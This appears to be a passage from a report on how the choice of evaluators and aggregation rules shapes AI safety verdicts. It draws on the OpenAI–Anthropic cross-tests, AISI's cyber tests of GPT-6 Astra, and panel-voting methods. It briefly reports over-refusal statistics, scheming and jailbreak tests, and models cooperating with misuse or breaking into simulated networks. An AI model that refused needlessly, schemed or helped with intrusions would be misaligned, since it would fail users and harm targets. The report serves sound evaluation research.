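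The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, such as a player's position or the league's country. The analysts' expertise, their prior beliefs about referees, and other analysts' ratings of each method's quality did not readily explain why the results differed. Someone who hired only the most experienced analysts, or only those with no strong opinion, could not have counted on a narrower range of answers.

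An appointer who wanted a particular verdict would have found evaluators' methods a more useful guide than their opinions. Of the 15 teams that let the baseline rate of red cards vary between players or referees, 12 found a significant effect. Of the eight that accounted for repeated records of the same people only by adjusting their margins of error, four did. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that an appointer should ask evaluators to commit to a method before seeing the data.

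### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, but the exercise is still a rare case of two developers examining the same systems.

The companies agreed on several points. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI's jailbreak tests also found o3 much harder to fool than the other two. This agreement is better evidence than a second test by the same company would be, because it comes from a competitor using different tests.

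The two companies' evaluations differed on o4-mini. It resisted most of OpenAI's jailbreaks, but Techzine lists it with the models that cooperated more often with misuse. Both findings could be correct, because a model may recognise a disguised request for dangerous information and still go along with a harmful task in a long simulated scenario. Someone who read only one company's report would have formed a different opinion of the model.

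Some differences between the models came from the scoring. In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that mistakes by the automated grader caused most of the gap. In one test, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked how to keep them out without breaking the law. The grader passed Sonnet 4's blunt refusal but failed Opus 4's answer, which listed lawful criteria such as income and rental history and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone. The grader made such mistakes on every model's answers, but more often on Claude's, probably because Claude redirected users more often and the grader favored flat refusals.

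Other results depended on the standard itself. OpenAI counted it as a failure when the Claude models answered a question about the most effective tactics for promoting racism "in the past". The answers presented segregation laws, propaganda and redlining as history. A history teacher on the panel might have passed them.

In tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made more things up. OpenAI treated Claude's refusals as a drawback for users, but an evaluator for a hospital might prefer them to made-up answers.

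The origin of the tests can also affect the verdict. Red teamers had found many of OpenAI's prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then reused them on Claude. This could make Claude look better than it was, because nobody had searched as hard for Claude's own weaknesses. OpenAI also built most of its tests for scheming, such as lying about a task, against its smaller reasoning models. On those tests, it found almost no difference between the two companies' models. OpenAI warned that the exercise did not support exact comparisons.

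The companies could estimate the evaluator effect more directly by exchanging stored answers. Each would score both sets without seeing the other's scores. Any disagreement would come from the scoring, since the prompts and answers would be identical. To measure the effect of test design as well, each company would write its own tests for the same criterion and run them on all the models.

### Government and private tests of GPT-6 Astra

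AISI's *Early lessons* describes the start of joint testing with its American counterpart, also a government institute. Joint tests let the institutes share expertise, but they can measure an evaluator effect only if each institute records its own verdict before the two confer. If the institutes agree on the tasks and scoring in advance, matching results show that the test is repeatable, but another team might have chosen different tasks. AISI thought at the time that the science of evaluation was too young for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

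In a more recent case, a public body agreed with a developer's verdict. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI concluded that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

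The agreement is fairly strong evidence about what the models can do. AISI had little discretion in counting successes, because a run either compromised the network or didn't. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 75%. But repeating the run only reduces the role of luck in the model's performance. It doesn't show whether another institute would have built a harder network, or would have thought breaking into this one justified the word "Critical".

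There were three reasons to hesitate over that word. The network had no active defenders, a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, and AISI knew OpenAI's rating when it published its own conclusion. But AISI is a government body that OpenAI does not own or staff, and a developer has little obvious reason to overstate how dangerous its product is.

Irregular, a private evaluator, ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. That failure is compatible with AISI's result if a "fully hardened" target is harder to attack than AISI's undefended network. An evaluator who thinks "Critical" should require success against such targets could still use Irregular's findings to argue for a lower rating.

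The two evaluators' tests also differed in how much improvement they showed. On AISI's network, OpenAI's models went from no successes to success in every run. On Irregular's separate exercises in simulated network attacks, the average success rate rose only from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Those exercises left little room for improvement, and a test can't reveal a difference between two models if it is too easy or too hard for both. Irregular's harder tests showed a bigger jump.

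Readers also need to know which version of the model each evaluator tested. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for its tests (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI reported that in its own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had therefore become both better at attacking networks and less willing to help users do so. An evaluator who tested its abilities could call it more dangerous, while one who tested its refusals could call it safer, and both could be right.

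### Running a second panel

A developer and a patients' group can each appoint a panel to judge the same cases, as suggested earlier for expert panels. The flip rate turns that check into a measurement:

flip rate = items on which the two panels reach different verdicts / items that both panels judge

For a chatbot that talks to users in distress, the check could work as follows:

1. **Fix the evidence.** The developer stores the chatbot's answers and gives both panels the same answers, criterion, instructions and pass mark. Otherwise a flip might come from a new version of the chatbot or a change in the wording.
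2. **Let someone else appoint.** The patients' group chooses the second panel under the same published rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest. The developer can object to a candidate who breaks those rules, but not to one whose views it dislikes.
3. **Keep the panels blind.** Neither panel learns the other's verdicts before it finishes. The NeurIPS organisers went further and didn't tell the 2021 committees that a second committee existed. A developer should run both panels before it announces a result, because the second panel can't easily ignore a verdict in the news.
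4. **Measure ordinary luck.** The developer and the patients' group each nominate ten people and split them at random into two panels of five. The flip rate between two panels with the same appointer shows how often verdicts change by chance. Each member also scores some answers twice.
5. **Compare the flip rates.** If panels with the same appointer differ on 15% of answers and panels with different appointers differ on 28%, the choice of appointer adds about 13 percentage points. With only two panels, the developer would see the 28% and couldn't tell how much of it was luck.
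6. **Report the direction of the flips and the overall result.** If 56 of 200 answers flip and 50 of those go from pass to fail, the second panel is stricter. If 28 go each way, the chatbot's total score stays the same, but the panels want the developer to fix different answers. The report should also state whether the chatbot as a whole would pass with each panel.

With 200 randomly chosen answers, a measured flip rate of 28% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. That margin accounts for chance in which answers were chosen, but not in who sits on each panel. Including only disputed answers would give a much higher rate that is a poor guide to ordinary use, so the developer should report disputed answers separately.

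A second panel need only judge a sample. NeurIPS sent a tenth of its papers to a second panel, which added about 10% to the reviewers' workload. A developer with 5,000 answers could have one panel judge them all and send a random 200 to other panels. It should draw that sample after the first panel has finished, so that the first panel can't take extra care over the answers that will be checked.

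## Combining and reporting divided verdicts

Suppose nine people judge whether a companion chatbot is safe enough to release. Three are under 30 (group A), three are 30 to 59 (group B) and three are 60 or over (group C). All of group A, one member of group B and nobody in group C call it unsafe. Combining their judgments into a single verdict requires a procedure called an aggregation rule. The table shows the results of applying five such rules to these nine votes.

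| The chatbot fails if... | Votes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| more than half of the evaluators object | 4 of 9 (44%) | Pass |
| more than half object, with groups weighted by their share of users | 70% | Fail |
| a majority of any one group objects | A objects 3–0 | Fail |
| majorities in at least two groups object | Only A | Pass |
| at least a third of the evaluators object | 4 of 9 (44%) | Fail |

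The second rule assumes that the three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the expected users:

0.6 × 3/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 0/3 = 0.70

*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) gives the general form. If v_i is 1 when evaluator i objects and 0 otherwise, and w_i is that evaluator's weight, the objectors win when:

Σ w_i v_i ≥ ½ Σ w_i

Each member of A has a weight of 0.2 here, six times that of a member of C. If one objector in A had voted the other way, the objectors' share would have dropped from 70% to 50%. The weights also depend on a forecast of who will use the chatbot. If the three groups made up 30%, 30% and 40% of users, only 40% of the weighted vote would object and the chatbot would pass.

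As with the weights for a rater pool, the appointer should fix the rule before seeing any votes.

Evaluators can use the same scale differently, so combining their scores takes extra care. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applies methods from wargame referees to panels of AI judges. Each judge gave a task a difficulty and a bonus, which together implied a chance of success. In one ruling, two judges set difficulties of 11 and 17, but after their bonuses were included, both implied a 65% chance. In 307 of 378 rulings, taking the median difficulty gave a different result from working back from the median chance. A safety panel has the same problem if one member's "moderate risk" is another's "high", so members should say what each grade means before they start grading.

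Training a model also involves an aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it. A standard reward model ranks replies by Borda count. Ali and colleagues reduced toxicity more by keeping every rating than by taking a majority vote. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat the whole process as a chain of aggregation steps and use voting theory to find where each step can go wrong.

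### Choosing whose judgments count

Jury learning requires whoever appoints the evaluators to state whose judgments should decide a case. Gordon, Lam and colleagues built it to moderate online comments (*Jury Learning*, 2022). They trained a model on 107,620 comments, each rated for toxicity by five people, to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment. A moderator then fills 12 seats by describing the jurors, for example as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's score and reports the median jury's decision. It can also report how many of the juries would have decided differently, and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the result.

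Eighteen moderators tried designing juries, and the researchers could analyse 16 of the designs. On average, the share of non-White people in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset. The juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be ones that had divided the original raters. But the juries and the classifier used different prediction models as well as different mixes of people, so the 13.6% doesn't measure the effect of the mix alone.

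The method has had mixed results since then. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) compared jury learning with several other methods on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity dataset, which used the same collection of comments as Gordon and colleagues. This may be because only 40% of the raters overlapped between the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. A new method that sends different demographic groups' ratings through different parts of the model did best on toxicity. On the 350 DICES safety conversations, where demographics predicted little, a fine-tuned general language model did best.

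These jurors' verdicts are predictions, and no real person on the jury has read the new comment. A developer could use the predictions to find cases on which groups might disagree, then give those cases to real people. Whoever selects the jury could also misuse the method by leaving out the group most likely to object. Gordon and colleagues therefore want organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let affected people challenge it.

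### Predicting the full range of ratings

Another approach is to train a model to predict the whole spread of ratings. For the companion chatbot, the model might predict that 44% of evaluators would object, or that 100% of group A would.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that tested how well models can predict disagreement among raters. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. They could predict the spread of labels, each rater's own label, or both. The three best systems predicted each rater's label first and derived the spread from those predictions. Examples of a rater's earlier labels helped the winning system a great deal. Demographics made almost no difference to it, though nationality and ethnicity did help one smaller model.

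Predicting individual raters' labels was still hard. On irony, with 506 raters, the best system got 28.9% of individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. On the statements task, the error rate fell from 34.5% to 12.4%, but the same four people had labelled the whole dataset and written explanations of their choices. None of the four datasets concerned safety, and every rater in the test data had also appeared in training. The results therefore don't show whether a model could predict the views of a newly recruited panel.

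A reward model can also predict a spread of scores rather than a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes models that predict an average and a variance, models that predict a probability for each grade, and sets of separate models whose range of answers gives the spread. For the first kind, choices between pairs of replies aren't enough to determine both the average and the variance, so the paper adds rough quality labels.

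Even knowing that 44% would object, the developer needs a threshold to decide whether to release the chatbot. But it can at least see how close the case is and which group is unhappy.

### Rewarding agreement between opposed groups

Cross-group rules favour whatever people on different sides can accept. The simplest is max-min agreement, which ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes its use in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Under this rule, the companion chatbot would score 0% because nobody in group A approved it. A second chatbot approved by one person in each group would score 33% and rank higher, although only three of the nine people approved it, compared with five for the companion chatbot.

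The best-known cross-group rule runs Community Notes, the system on the social network X in which volunteers write corrections to posts and rate one another's notes. It models each rating roughly as:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates the positions from past ratings. If only people on one side like a note, the last term explains their support and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. If people who usually disagree both like it, its estimated helpfulness rises, and X publishes the note once that estimate reaches 0.40.

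X switched to this rule from a majority rule in February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares 8,805 notes from before and after the switch. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, although negative ratings of one another's notes rose from 32% to 39% of interactions. The new rule left more notes without a decision. Ten independent evaluators gave a sample of the later notes higher marks on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. X's user base was also changing at the time, so the study can't prove that the rule caused the changes.

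The rule can be easy to sabotage. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. With honest raters and a realistic number of ratings per note, it withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, it withheld all of them. The filter meant to remove raters who disagree with the consensus failed because these raters had shifted the consensus.

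Using such a rule for safety raises two further problems. First, there is no cross-group agreement on the companion chatbot, because A won't call it safe and C won't call it unsafe. X can leave a note undecided, but a developer has to either release the chatbot or hold it back, so the outcome depends on which of these is the default. Second, if young people object to companion chatbots often enough, the algorithm will attribute their objections to their general position and give them less weight. Giving them less weight makes sense if young people are just hostile to such products, but it is dangerous if they understand a risk that older evaluators haven't encountered.

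### Setting a lower threshold for severe harms

A majority rule treats wrongly blocking a system as no worse than wrongly releasing it. If one mistake costs more, the threshold should move. Let p be the probability that the system would cause the harm. Blocking it has the lower expected cost when:

p > cost of wrongly blocking / (cost of wrongly blocking + cost of wrongly releasing)

If wrongly releasing a system would be nine times as bad as wrongly blocking it, the developer should block it whenever the probability of severe harm is above 10%. The share of evaluators who object is not that probability. If four out of nine object, all four might think severe harm is nearly certain, or they might think it is merely possible. Evaluators should therefore estimate the probability of severe harm as well as vote.

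Several recent medical tests use rules of this kind:

- *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) has a panel of judges score seven kinds of harm and calls an answer critical if the median score for any one of them reaches 0.4. An answer that scores 0.8 on one kind and 0 on the other six averages only 0.11, but the rule still flags it.
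- *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) takes the most severe score as the overall risk. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5 out of 5, and no amount of good advice elsewhere in the answer can lower that.
- *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) gives a veto to one of three judges. If the safety judge's score is low enough, it becomes the final score. Otherwise, the rule averages all three.

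The first rule is strict across kinds of harm but not across judges. If only one judge in three notices a dangerous drug interaction, the median won't reflect that judge's concern. The veto prevents this only if that judge is the safety judge.

Stricter rules also produce more false alarms. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, used two judge models to decide whether attacks on 12 models had succeeded. On one part of the test, the average success rate was 30.9% when a success verdict from either judge was enough and 13.8% when both judges had to agree. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under both rules. The choice of rule therefore matters less to a buyer looking for the safest model than to a regulator with a fixed limit of, say, 20%.

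Someone also has to decide which harms are severe. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) notes that developers who use trained raters base severity on written guidelines, while those who use a crowd base it on the crowd's collective judgment. A low threshold for severe harms does little to protect a group if the guidelines class the worst harms it faces as minor.

### Should a verdict preserve disagreement?

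Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that discarding disagreement makes AI systems less accurate as well as less fair. People with different backgrounds know different things, and those who expect to be challenged look harder for evidence. People who have worked together to understand and resist a form of oppression may recognise harms that others miss. Learning that well-informed people disagree is also a reason to be less confident.

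They apply this to factual questions too. In their example, an evaluator spots a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the model's answer. Her colleagues miss it and outvote her. A cross-group rule might do no better, because it also depends on agreement between people who never hear one another's reasons.

Fazelpour and Fleisher don't think every minority view deserves protection, or that belonging to a group is enough to understand its problems. Adding more women to a panel, for example, won't necessarily add anyone who has thought hard about online harassment, so they suggest recruiting through community and advocacy organisations. They also accept that debate takes time and causes friction, and they propose limiting who discusses what with whom and asking evaluators for reasons as well as labels.

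There are still good arguments for a single clear rule. The developer must eventually decide whether to release the chatbot, and if it has only a list of opinions, its managers will choose which to follow. Vetoes also invite abuse, as the simulations of Community Notes suggest. A competitor's supporters could block the companion chatbot by winning over only two people in one group.

Honest mistakes can also trigger a veto, so each group that gains one makes it harder to release any system, even a safe one. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of objecting to a safe system by mistake. A simple majority of nine evaluators would wrongly reject it only 2% of the time. If the nine are split into three groups of three, and a majority in any group can block the system, the figure rises to 28%. With ten such groups, it is 67%.

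Whoever defines the groups also gains power. Suppose that a majority in any group can block the chatbot, and only three of the nine evaluators object. If the groups are based on age and all three objectors are under 30, the under-30 group blocks the chatbot. If the appointer instead groups the same people by country and each group has one objector, no group has a majority against the chatbot and it passes.

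Most of this conflict disappears if the panel handles reasons and votes separately. An objection such as the privacy expert's can be checked, so the panel should investigate it before voting even if only one person raises it. The vote can then follow a fixed rule, with vetoes only for a short list of severe harms and only when the objectors give a reason. Discussion can expose a missed fact, but it may not produce agreement on its own, since it barely increased agreement between the NeurIPS committees.

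The developer may also have more than two options. It could release the companion chatbot to people over 30 while it works on what group A disliked. That would satisfy most of the evaluators, though not the member of B who objected.

### Asking evaluators how their background affects their judgment

In *Reclaiming the Loop*, Munir (2026) proposes using raters' reasons when combining their labels, so that a well-explained dissent isn't lost. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested a way to collect such reasons, called reflexive annotating. They asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. The workers first described their ethnicity, gender and ability, and how these had affected their lives. After rating each text, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged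 the parts of their identity that seemed relevant and explained why. Five of them later gave hour-long interviews.

The answers included information that a demographic form would not have collected. One Black woman cited her gender when judging the job advertisement and her ethnicity when judging the skincare one. Another worker called the job advertisement "very fair" but then noticed that asking for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. Some workers also said which kinds of discrimination they knew little about, which would help whoever chooses the evaluators decide whom else to ask.

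The tags weren't always reliable. One worker objected that poorer people couldn't afford the skincare products, yet tagged the comment "gender". The texts were designed to raise questions about gender, and the workers had just spent time thinking about their identities. Both may have encouraged them to give identity-based reasons. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that reflection made the judgments better.

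It was also demanding for the workers. Some revisited painful memories or felt guilty about their advantages, and others gave very brief answers, probably because they had decided not to engage. One was uneasy about sharing intimate information until she felt sure that the platform would keep it private. Even without a name, a combination of ethnicity, disability, age and personal history can identify someone. Explaining a dissent more fully in public therefore makes it easier to work out who dissented.

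The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £2.40 per text. At that rate, having three people judge each of 5,000 chatbot answers would cost £36,000 and take 4,000 hours. Experienced raters would be faster because they could skip the introduction, but using the method only for disputed cases makes more sense. The appointer should make personal questions optional, pay for the extra time and keep the full answers private.

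### What to publish with a verdict

Published evaluations have often left out the facts a reader needs to judge the evaluators. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports on frontier models, issued between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed various details. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested but only 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three described the evaluators' backgrounds. The scores measure disclosure, so a low score doesn't mean the evaluation was bad. Some later reports, including METR's, disclose much more about funding and terms, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions now call for such disclosure.

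A record for the companion chatbot could look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Published record |
|---|---|
| Who judged | Nine adults, three from each age group, including two nurses. No one has worked for the developer. |
| Who chose and paid them | A university drew them by lot from 60 applicants. The developer paid the university a fixed fee in advance. |
| What they judged | 200 stored conversations with version 2.1, with its safeguards on |
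| What they were told | The full criterion, instructions and training examples (attached) |
| Rule | Weighted majority, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The university fixed these before the vote. |
| How they split | A 3–0, B 1–2 and C 0–3 for "unsafe". Weighted total: 70%. |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Dissent | Five members thought that the chatbot's reminders to contact friends were an adequate safeguard. |
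| Expiry and appeals | Valid for version 2.1 only. Appeals to the university within 30 days. |

Reporting the split lets readers apply another rule. Readers who think every evaluator should count equally can see that the chatbot would have passed. The developer can also learn from the dissent what the evaluators disagreed about, which the numbers don't show. Here the dissenters are the majority of the panel, so leaving them out would badly mislead readers.

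With panels this small, publishing the split by group can reveal how people voted. Anyone who knows that a person was in group A can tell how that person voted. The appointer should warn evaluators of this beforehand, or publish only the overall split and let an independent reviewer see the breakdown by group.

### How to appeal

Staufer and colleagues recommend that reports give contact details and "avenues for corrections". These help when a figure is wrong but are not enough when someone thinks the panel itself was unsuitable. For that, Gordon and colleagues point to the Batson challenge in American courts, which lets a party object that the other side removed jurors for an impermissible reason. Someone could similarly object that whoever appointed the panel had excluded every candidate with experience of self-harm.

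An appeal needs limited grounds, or an unhappy developer could keep demanding new panels until one passed its chatbot. Sensible grounds would be:

1. The panel relied on a factual error, such as testing the wrong version.
2. Someone broke the published rules, for instance by changing the weights after the vote or hiding a conflict of interest.
3. The appointer excluded relevant people without a good reason.
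4. Important new evidence has appeared.

Users and dissenting evaluators need the same right to appeal as the developer. If only the developer can appeal, the process will correct wrongful failures but not wrongful passes.

People who had no part in the first verdict should hear the appeal. If the complaint concerns an error of fact or procedure, they can correct it and apply the original rule again. If it concerns who sat on the panel, a new panel should judge the same stored conversations without knowing how the first one voted. A chatbot that failed should stay off the market during the appeal. If someone appeals a pass and alleges severe harm, the developer should pause the release until the reviewers have at least checked whether the allegation is plausible.

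The reviewers should publish their decision and reasons alongside the original verdict. When a case raises a question the criterion doesn't answer, such as whether reminders to contact friends count as a safeguard, they should refer the question to whoever wrote the criterion. Otherwise, the next panel will have to settle the same question and may settle it differently.
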